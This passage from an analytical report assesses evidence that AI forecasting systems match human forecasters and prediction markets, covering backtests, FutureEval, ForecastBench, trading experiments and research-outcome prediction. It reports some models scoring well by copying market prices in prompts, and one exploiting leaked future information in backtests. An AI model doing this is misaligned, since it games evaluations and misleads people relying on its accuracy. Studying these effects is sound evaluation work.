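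Even with both sources, the models' average score was worse than that of a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of the questions. Some of these errors came from the public record. For example, every published forecast of one film's opening weekend was too high, so searching only gave the models more overestimates. An archive that excludes later facts still contains the mistakes people were making at the time.

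### What a backtest can establish

A backtest can show that a system is worse than the market more reliably than it can show that the two are equal. Leakage usually helps the system, so one that trails the market even in a backtest, as the AIA Forecaster did on heavily traded questions, would probably trail in live use too. A narrow win is harder to interpret because leakage could explain it, although Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that leakage inflated any particular published result.

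Backtests can also measure a large effect within one system, such as the value of search, especially when the evidence comes from a frozen archive. They are less reliable for comparing systems, because some systems exploit leaks more than others, as gpt-oss-120b did.

More questions don't help much if they depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins that all land heads two-thirds of the time or all land heads one-third of the time, depending on one hidden event with even odds. A forecaster who always says 50% has an average log penalty of 0.69 in either case. One who guesses the outcome of the hidden event and forecasts accordingly averages 0.64 if the guess is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. When many systems compete, the winner probably guessed right. A presidential election could play the same role in a set of questions about the following year's policies.

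As a remedy, they suggest repeating the test from several forecast dates. The results can change considerably. When Wang and colleagues ran an earlier version of their test on 232 questions dated 1 March 2026, access to the archive worsened DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 0.211 to 0.225, while two other models' scores barely changed. That version allowed only 20 tool calls per question instead of 100, so the date may not be the cause of the difference.

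## Live contests between AI systems and human forecasters

In a live contest, people and AI systems forecast events that have not happened yet, so neither training data nor a search engine can reveal the outcomes. This avoids the main concern about backtests, but live samples are small because questions take months to resolve and skilled forecasters are expensive. Some contests compare AI systems with paid professionals and others with volunteers. The best-known claim that AI systems match human forecasters relies on forecasts that people made in 2024.

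### Ten professionals against ten systems

Metaculus runs the most closely controlled comparison, a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 systems answered 297 questions about events due by the end of May. Metaculus's examples of typical questions are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the systems.

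Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median on yes-or-no questions. For the AI team, it picked the ten systems with the best total scores on questions the Pros had not answered, so a system could not join through luck on the questions used to compare the teams.

The table shows the systems' average head-to-head score in each season. A negative score means that the Pros were more accurate.

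| Season | Systems' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Metaculus gives the intervals for the first five seasons. The summer interval is an estimate calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported on 1 December 2026.

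The 19-point improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is unlikely to be luck, since it is about four times its standard error. The first four seasons showed no clear trend, and Metaculus points out that a true score of −15 would fit all of them. The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so it does not show whether the systems improved gradually or suddenly.

The improvement came sooner than Metaculus had projected. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval under that name in February, it expected AI to pass the Pros by mid-2027. The launch statement also describes a separate ranking of individual models that all use one standard prompt. Competing this way is a harder test for AI than competing as a team of ten purpose-built systems.

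### Question types, individuals and team size

In spring 2026, the systems trailed the human forecasters by 2.5 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on the 21 questions that asked for a number. In the second quarter of 2025, they had trailed on all three types, by 14.8, 32.9 and 23.2 points respectively. The overall result in spring 2026 was close because of the numeric questions. On the other two types combined, the systems trailed by about 2.8 points. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small groups of questions.

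The Pros did better than the systems on 64% of the questions, but the systems tended to win by larger margins. The Pros' forecasts may have been slightly too extreme, since such forecasts can be closer on most questions and still be less accurate on average. The published totals are not enough to tell whether they were.

The best individual Pros still rank above the best individual systems. On the 99 shared questions in spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every system. The leading system, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5 points per question, compared with 25.3 for the best Pro, though their uncertainty intervals overlapped. By summer, Pros held the top four places but only six of the top ten.

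In spring, the ten Pros individually averaged about 22.6 points and the ten highest-ranked systems about 17.3. That gap of roughly 5 points was wider than the 1.25-point gap between the teams, so taking a median seems to have helped the systems more than the Pros. This would happen if the systems' mistakes were larger and less alike, so that more of their error canceled out.

Adding more systems helped only up to a point. In spring, the best system alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, though the decline leveled off at about 50 members. In summer, a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08. Most of those systems were much weaker than the top ten, so the median of all their forecasts mainly reflected the weak ones.

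FutureEval leaves out some of what professional forecasters do. It does not require entrants to update their forecasts, and every question resolves within a few months, so forecasters get little credit for skill at revising estimates as news arrives or predicting events several years ahead.

### Why a high p-value does not show equality

The summer p-value of 0.935 is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points, in either direction, if the two teams were equally accurate. The results are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but they are also compatible with many differences in accuracy, so the high p-value is far from proof that the teams are equal. A contest with only a handful of questions would usually produce a high p-value even if one side were much better.

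The summer result is weaker evidence of equality than the spring one, although its gap is smaller and its p-value higher. The standard error was about 1.8 points in spring and, judging by the p-value, about 3.2 in summer. The intervals allow for a true Pro lead of up to 4.9 points in spring and 6.6 in summer. If the true gap was the same in both seasons, the pooled estimate is a Pro lead of about 1 point, with an interval from a 4-point Pro lead to a 2-point lead for the systems.

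To show that two teams are equal for practical purposes, a researcher must choose a gap too small to matter and show that the true gap is very probably smaller. The usual test requires the whole 90% interval for the gap to fall inside the chosen limits. For spring 2026 that interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so the data support equality to within 5 points but not 3. Showing equality to within 1 point would take about 900 similar questions, even if the observed gap were zero.

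A buyer of forecasts may not need that much precision. At the end of the spring interval most favorable to the Pros, the gap is 4.9 points, which is the difference in score between a forecast of 67% and one of 70% when the event happens. The data show that neither team was far ahead on questions like these, but they are too few to show which was better.

### ForecastBench's questions and its difficulty adjustment

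ForecastBench, the benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers far more questions than FutureEval. Software creates its dataset questions by filling templates from databases, including conflict records, US economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. Its market questions come from the public platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's software collects new questions and outcomes every night. Entrants may use any tools, including market prices, so not all of their forecasts are independent.

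The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often concern novel, one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data and establishing base rates, which suits language models.

The human benchmark is the median forecast of the superforecasters who took part in 2024. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that none of the superforecasters' questions overlap with those of the latest models. The institute therefore adjusts every score for question difficulty. The basic idea is to link the two sets of questions through forecasters who answered both. The figures below are invented.

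| Forecaster | Brier score on 2024 questions | Brier score on 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | Did not answer |
| Models that answered both sets | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| New system | Did not answer | 0.13 |

The linking models scored 0.04 worse on the newer questions. If superforecasters had also scored 0.04 worse on them, their score would have been 0.14, slightly worse than the new system's. If they had scored only 0.02 worse, their score would have been 0.12, which beats the new system. Nobody can check which assumption is right without asking superforecasters the new questions. The institute's own calculation is more elaborate, but it also has to infer how superforecasters would have done from how other forecasters did.

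### The claim of parity in July 2026

At the start of 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 on the adjusted Brier score. Bastani and colleagues equated this gap to about a year of progress and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They also projected parity in June on dataset questions and in August on market questions. The overall date is later than both, even though the overall score combines these two question types, which suggests that the projections were rough.

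The gap closed faster than that on some measures. In spring, superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index (Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the institute announced that systems had "likely reached parity" overall, and that the system from the company Cassi had become the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

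The institute tested whether each leading system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The last p-value corresponds to a superforecaster lead of about 1.1 standard errors, which is too small to rule out luck but, with no other information, would make it more likely than not that the superforecasters are better. The data for Cassi's system give little evidence that either side is better.

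The institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time, and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. The intervals for many systems overlap substantially, so it considers the results more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

The large number of entries also makes it more likely that one will rank above the superforecasters by luck. Respondents to a survey that the institute published in February 2026 warned that this would eventually happen, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 10% chance of ranking above the superforecasters, the chance that at least one did so would be 88%. In practice, their luck is partly shared because they answer many of the same questions. By July, 17 submissions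 ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions. One entry's luck cannot explain that, but an error in the difficulty adjustment could.

### The objection to the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses, rejects the claim of parity. It argues that the institute compares improving systems with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their estimates. The company also says that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

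The age of the forecasts matters if superforecasters have improved since 2024 or if the difficulty adjustment is inaccurate. They may have improved, since the company now uses AI throughout its own work, and the adjustment is hard to check. The company's complaint about people working alone is only partly fair, because the superforecasters could read each other's reasoning for part of the 2024 study and the benchmark uses their median forecast. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with a crowd of people is unfair. This objection applies less to systems that combine several models, as Cassi's does.

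Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that language models have not equaled superforecasters in its own client work, but it calls this a small sample. It also says that Metaculus's Pros have beaten AI by a large margin in every contest. That was a fair summary of the first half of 2025, when the Pros led by 18 to 20 points. In September 2026, however, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the much closer spring result.

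The simplest way to settle the dispute is to have superforecasters answer current questions. The institute promised such a round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which decision-makers propose questions covering several time horizons and forecasters update their estimates.

### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and systems had entered the summer contest. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak linked to the ship MV Hondius would affect at least five people who had not been passengers. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the system.

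The Cup is open to anyone, and the strongest human forecasters do not necessarily enter. People competed for shares of a $5,000 prize fund, while Metaculus (2026) does not let AI systems win prizes in the Cup. Scores depend on how accurate a forecast is and how long it stays accurate, so entrants gain by answering early and updating often. Software can recheck every question each morning, which few volunteers will do for a share of that fund. Such frequent updating helps anyone who needs current forecasts, but it means a high rank partly reflects diligence.

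Luck also has a large effect on rank in a contest of some fifty questions, and the winner among hundreds of entrants is likely to be both skilled and lucky. In the spring FutureEval contest, the best Pro's average after 99 questions had an interval of plus or minus 6.4 points, which would have been about 9 points with 50 questions. Fewer than 5 points separated the first Pro from the ninth, so the order of the leading forecasters could easily have been different.

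Repeated good results are better evidence of a system's skill than one. Preseen's system came third of more than 1,200 entrants in the spring Cup, then finished outside the top five in summer. When Liang's system won the Cup, it was also leading a separate Metaculus tournament for AI systems, so its success is less likely to have been luck. Even so, finishing above a few hundred volunteers does not show that a system would beat a team of Pros.

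In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and gives ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as examples. FutureEval's comparison with current professionals supports the more cautious claim that a team of the best AI systems performs close to a team of Pros, and that the best individual forecasters are still human.

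### Political scientists, a crowd and three systems

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares forecasts from subject experts, Metaculus members and AI systems built by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The forecasts cover whether particular threats to democracy will occur in each of two periods, 2025–2026 and 2027–2028.

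The political scientists answered six of the questions in a survey. Because experts had been too pessimistic in past surveys, Bright Line Watch adjusted their median forecasts downward to match how often such events had happened. The forecasts were similar on some questions, such as whether habeas corpus (the right to challenge a detention in court) would be suspended in 2027–2028, where all were between 4% and 11%. On other questions, the AI systems' forecasts differed from the rest. For example, the systems gave a 26–42% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026, compared with 14% from the adjusted experts and 17% from Metaculus members.

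The largest disagreements were about events that might already have happened. The table shows six of them for 2025–2026.

| Event | Metaculus members | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior military leader joins an election campaign | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| An agency gives a firm $100m after a $1m payment to a group linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
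| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Not enough evidence |
| The Justice Department announces a case against a leading opposition figure | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Not enough evidence |
| The administration alters or delays a major economic figure | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Not enough evidence |
| The president or an official orders police not to enforce a court ruling | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Not enough evidence |

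On the first question, Preseen's and FutureSearch's systems found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed in January 2026 to run for Congress, less than six months after leaving active duty. This met the resolution rule, but months later Metaculus members still gave the event a 7% chance. On the second, FutureSearch's system cited a government contract with the private prison company GEO Group, which had donated to a group that supports Trump. Metaculus resolved both questions as Yes because of these findings.

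On the other four questions, Bright Line Watch judged that the evidence the systems cited did not meet the rules, though the events could still happen before the end of 2026. These systems searched more thoroughly than the crowd but read the rules too loosely. Mantic's system stayed closer to the crowd on these four, but it missed both events that the others found.

The crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecast agreed much more closely for 2027–2028, a period that had not yet begun, than for 2025–2026, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.30 respectively. Part of the agreement for 2027–2028 was easy to achieve, because both gave high probabilities to events that had just occurred. Excluding those events lowers the correlation to 0.65.

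However, agreeing with the crowd does not show that a system is accurate, and a system could agree by looking up the crowd's forecast. The dates of the forecasts also differ. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. An early test will be a question about how the experts will rate American democracy at the end of 2026. They rated it 60 out of 100 in July. Metaculus members forecast a rating of 51, and Mantic's and FutureSearch's systems both forecast 56.

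### Forecasts further ahead

Live evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce. FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup cover a few months at a time, and the longer-range questions on ForecastBench had not yet resolved in early 2026. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes people still have an advantage over periods of years, but competent systems are too new for a rigorous test. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment gives a reason to expect such an advantage, arguing that machines are "backward looking by definition" where data are sparse and conditions are changing. Felin and Holweg make a similar argument.

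The longest live result comes from a yearly contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten with Metaculus. GreeneiBot2 came ninth of 2,975 entrants in the 2025 contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026). One of Metaculus's own simple systems, which used the older model o1, came eleventh. Both were in the top 0.4% of a mostly human field. This is some evidence that accuracy does not collapse beyond a few months, but it has the same weakness as the Cup, and many decisions about infrastructure or defense require forecasts more than a year ahead.

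Long-range forecasts take years to score, and asking more questions does not shorten the wait. The forecasts that Mantic's system made in June 2026 for 2027–2028 will not all have outcomes until the start of 2029. By then the system will be two and a half years old, and its score will be weak evidence of how well its replacement forecasts.

Long-range decisions also often depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. Systems have improved since, but the experts he spoke to still thought they were worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting. The institute was working on a new test.

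## Whether AI forecasts add anything to the market price

An AI system can score well on some questions without forecasting, by copying the price from a prediction market. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. These prices are hard to beat. In backtests, heavily traded markets were more accurate than the AIA Forecaster, and Polymarket was more accurate than small models trained on outcomes.

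Researchers can check whether a system adds anything to the market price by running it with and without the price, measuring how closely its forecasts resemble the price, or testing whether its forecasts are more accurate than the price. ForecastBench's public data allow all three checks.

### The same model with and without the price

ForecastBench's market questions come with the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before forecasts are due. The organizers run their own baseline models, which have no search tools, on these questions with and without that price in the prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis published under a pseudonym in August, compared 2,916 such pairs. The median score on the Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than the 50 that a constant forecast of 50% earns.

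Other sources agree that seeing the market price improves AI forecasts, but by much less. Dominus's medians, converted to Brier scores, improved from 0.235 to 0.102, a gain of 0.13. Karger and colleagues' 2024 figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a gain of 0.026. Their method should if anything have overstated the benefit, because they scored unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast, which favors a model that stays close to the crowd. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found a median gain of 0.033 across 17 models in the same 2024 round. Dominus pooled 30 runs, so later rounds may explain the larger gain.

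Even the smaller effect shaped the rankings. Vaticinus Research, a group that builds forecasting systems, ranked 130 combinations of model and prompt on the market questions from July 2024. Fourteen of the top 15 had the market price in the prompt. GPT-4o came first with a Brier score of 0.100, but the price alone did better, at 0.069.

### Resemblance to the price

In 2025, GPT-4.5 led ForecastBench's ranking on market questions, ahead of several newer models. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. The institute concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the market price. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited the correlation when it disputed the claim that AI had reached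 parity with superforecasters, and complained that nobody had checked whether the current leaders were also copying.

Dominus checked how closely forecasts across the whole benchmark matched market prices. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, including nine above 0.99. One anonymous entry in the top 30 came within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its questions.

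An AI forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the market. Exact matches on uncertain questions are stronger evidence of copying, since two forecasters working separately will rarely both arrive at 37%. A system can also start from the price and adjust it, so a forecast that differs from the price may still depend on it.

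### What copying would score

ForecastBench adjusts each score on a market question by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a forecaster who always submitted that price would have an adjusted score of zero. The benchmark then adds a constant for the average difficulty of the questions and converts the result to the Brier Index. Dominus used these rules to calculate that copying the price in the prompt, which was ten days older than the due-date price and slightly less accurate, would score 70.93 on the index.

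| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Price in the prompt, unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Price on the due date, unchanged | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The baseline models would have done better by copying the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored about five points more than a forecaster that only copied the price would have, but some of that lead could be luck.

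Dominus tested whether each of 527 entries differed in accuracy from the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. About 90 entries could plausibly have been exactly as accurate as the price. If they were, about two would pass an uncorrected significance test by luck. Two did pass, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017).

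Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark in 2024, before anyone knew the outcomes. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out in July because it ranked first on largely the same data.

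Some of the 442 may have done no worse than the older price in the prompt, because the test compares each entry with the more recent due-date price. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored at or below 70.93, the score for copying the older price.

The superforecasters did not forecast independently either, because all 90 market questions in their set displayed the market price. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 of those questions that have resolved, their median forecast scored 0.083 and the due-date price scored 0.100. Karger and colleagues reported a score of 0.074 for the superforecasters on market questions, but that figure included unresolved questions scored against the crowd forecast.

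Comparing index scores from different months can mislead. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the question pool had become harder on average, which lowers everyone's index. Their forecasts date from 2024, and their lead over the market did not change. In April, the due-date price would have scored 76.3, slightly above the 75.8 of the best AI entry at the time.

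### Information that the price lacks

A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. Vaticinus Research measured this by fitting a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, adding a system's forecast to the formula, and calculating how much the log score improved. A forecast that copies the price doesn't improve the score. Across 25 rounds and about 371,000 forecasts, the standard models improved the log score by an average of 0.001, or 0.1 points on the scale of the head-to-head score. Newer models did no better than older ones. For 23 superforecasters in the 2024 round, the improvement was about 0.09, or 9 points.

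The contrast partly reflects access to news. The standard models mostly worked without live search, while the superforecasters could read news published after the date of the displayed price. Vaticinus Research gives that price a score of 0.131 on the superforecasters' questions, well behind the 0.100 that Dominus gives for the due-date price, so the older price apparently left out a good deal of information. Systems with search and other tools, entered by outside teams, averaged 0.004, but almost nothing without their best round. The human figure also comes from one round of 56 questions.

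Models have become better at forecasting without seeing the market price. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best baseline models were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on market questions, more than twice the rate for entries that could see the price. This improvement can still add nothing to the market price if the models are only catching up with what traders already know.

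### Federal Reserve decisions

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions in a backtest that began with November 2024. The AI system was about as accurate as the market, according to Good Judgment's summary of the test, which is the source used here. This is probably because the system drew on market prices. In its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it had listed Polymarket and a tracker based on futures prices among its starting points.

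In September 2025, the superforecasters did better than both the market and the AI system. They put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, which summarizes another *Financial Times* article, reports that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on Federal Reserve decisions in 2024–2025.

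These differences are small in absolute terms. If the market price implied a 92% probability, its Brier score for the September meeting was 0.0064. A forecast of 100% scores better by that amount when it is right but worse by 0.154 when it is wrong, so one mistake would cancel the gain from 24 correct forecasts. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so 24 forecasts would take three years.

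Markets are especially strong on this subject. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports on a study in which Kalshi outperformed professional forecasters. A forecaster can still improve on a market that favors the right outcome every time, as the September example shows, but only by giving that outcome a higher probability than the market does.

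### Why profit differs from accuracy

Trading seems to offer a cleaner test, because copying the price earns nothing. If an event has a true chance *p*, the expected profit on a contract is

Expected profit = *p* − price − trading costs

Suppose a system forecasts 50% and the price is 40 cents. If the forecast is right, the system's expected profit is 10 cents per contract before costs. If the true probability is 45%, the expected profit is 5 cents, and if the market is right, it is zero and the system still pays the costs. A good forecaster can lose money because it trades only when it disagrees with the market, and its own mistakes are a common reason for disagreement.

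In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave six general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. One version of Grok was up 15.5% on 6 February but finished down 20.0%, so a shorter test could have made it look successful.

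Trading costs probably contributed to the losses. The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, and one model made 886 trades. Overconfidence may have contributed too. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions. During the experiment's last month, the six models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose from the whole exchange rather than a fixed list, and lost only 1.1% on average. None of them had the specialized software of the best forecasting systems, so the experiment provides little evidence about how those systems would perform.

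The share of bets won is a poor guide to profit because profit also depends on the price paid. The same version of Grok won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket but lost 1.85%, while another model won only 10.5% of its bets and almost broke even. A trader who pays 80 cents each for contracts that win 71.4% of the time loses an average of 8.6 cents per contract.

Profit also depends on decisions that involve no forecasting. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed past markets with the same forecasts and changed only the rules for choosing and sizing bets. In this small, preliminary test, those rules materially affected the results. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed Kalshi trading in cryptocurrency, weather and sports. Fees and losing contracts hurt traders who simply traded a lot, while a rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average, without forecasting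 the event, could stay competitive in volatile markets.

Other benchmarks test trading on current markets. *PolyBench*, by Cheng, Liu and Long (2026), covers both forecasting and trading on live prediction-market data, so it can be used to separate the two skills. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ranks 21 models by their return on stocks and on Polymarket, but one of them would come first even if none had any skill.

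### Reported winnings

The best-known profits come from companies that build forecasting systems. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio, which started with $100,000, had gained 6% since June. It also reported that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

It is unclear whether FutureSearch's gain was in real money. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio from February 2026 as a simulation. The newspaper described real-world betting, so the company may have started trading real money by June.

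The February portfolio shows how much luck can affect such a result. FutureSearch forecast 153 markets and took 24 positions. Four of those positions, which made up nearly a third of the money invested, depended largely on whether Jasmine Crockett or James Talarico won a Senate primary in Texas. Luck can have a large effect even when bets are independent. If a trader with $100,000 placed 25 independent even-odds bets of $2,000 each, luck alone would give the total return a standard deviation of 10%, so a 6% gain would be weak evidence of skill.

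The Preseen developer's return is much harder to attribute to luck, but the developer needed less skill than its size suggests. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes almost 16 doublings. If a million people each staked everything on 16 successive fair double-or-nothing bets, about 15 of them would succeed. A long record of small, separate bets would be far stronger evidence against luck than the total is.

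This problem is called survivorship bias. People hear about the traders who won, while those who lost their $35 have no reason to announce it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander says he heard about the winnings from the developer himself at a prediction-market conference. Real-money experiments avoid this bias when they report every entrant, as Zhang and colleagues did.

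Small stakes also make high percentage returns easier. Alexander estimates that a trader can put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced market before the price corrects. FutureSearch could place only about half of its simulated $100,000 at acceptable prices. It disagreed most with the market about the number of SpaceX launches in February, giving a 45% chance to an outcome the market put at 6%, but it could invest only $60 because so few contracts were on offer. The Preseen developer told Alexander that he could not repeat his return because his system had taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems had arrived.

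Part of the profit may come from speed. Suppose news raises the chance of an event to 90% while the price is still 60 cents. A system that reads the news within a minute can buy at 60 cents before slower traders push the price to 90. The system profits by being early, but an hour later its forecast is no better than the market's. A person could make the same judgement, but could not watch hundreds of markets at once.

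Traders can also choose which markets to trade in. According to *The Opportunity*, FutureSearch avoids sports and cryptocurrency, where specialists have better data. A profit on the remaining markets would show that its system can find some wrong prices, but not that it is more accurate than the market overall.

### Contests that hide human forecasts

In Metaculus's FutureEval contests, the AI systems cannot see the Pro forecasters' numbers, so copying them cannot explain the near-tie in 2026. This makes FutureEval better evidence of independent skill than ForecastBench's market questions. But the systems can search the web, and some look up similar questions or market prices.

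Leaving the market price out of the prompt will become less effective as systems get better at searching. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that capable models could look up prices on their own. An organizer can block market sites, log the pages each system opens, or ask questions that no market covers. An organizer can also collect one forecast before showing the price and another afterwards. The blind forecast would measure independent skill and be more useful to average with the price. The revised forecast would show whether the system can improve on the market price after receiving it.

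## Tests on research and complex analysis

Forecasting contests give every entrant a ready-made question and usually score the answer within months. Research and policy analysis take many more steps, including deciding what evidence would settle the question and noticing when an approach has failed. There may also never be an event that shows whether the result was good. Tests of AI systems on such work range from predicting the result of one experiment, which is close to ordinary forecasting, to carrying out a whole research project.

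### Predicting which research idea will work

In BrainBench (Luo and colleagues, 2024), experts and language models read two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one genuine and one with altered results. The models picked the genuine version more often than the experts did. A model might do this by noticing which text is more coherent, without knowing how the experiment would turn out. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider the task easy, because even a small fine-tuned model scored above 80%.

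Their own test is harder. Each question describes two ideas with the same purpose, such as two ways to get a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asks which did better on a set of benchmarks. The descriptions leave out all results. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search papers published before June 2024. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after that date.

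On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right 29 times (64.4%), and the majority vote of five specialists was right 22 times (48.9%). Picking the best specialist for each topic with hindsight would have raised the human score to 60%. Treated as separate samples, the two results differ by about 1.5 standard errors, so luck could explain the system's seven-pair lead. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair and had little shared opinion for a vote to reflect. Each agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people voting by coin toss.

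Over all 1,585 test pairs, fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 52% to 77%. A model had to give the same correct answer with the two ideas in either order, so random guessing would have scored 25%, although Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than guessing. Part of the gain from training may therefore come from more consistent answers.

To check for memorization, the researchers tested the system on 33 pairs built on unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out. The system was right on 21. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the skill extends to unpublished work.

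Later studies support the view that models need records of past results for this task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned on outcomes matched or outperformed frontier models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Knowledge from earlier experiments improved the models' ranking of untried changes by 0.27 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. This knowledge could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

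### Predicting the effects of policies and programs

A treatment effect is the difference a program makes, which economists estimate by comparing people who receive the program with people who do not. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans that researchers had registered before running such trials and asked them to predict the effects. One question was how a set of pricing offers would change the share of a shop's visitors who buy something. The models had no search tools.

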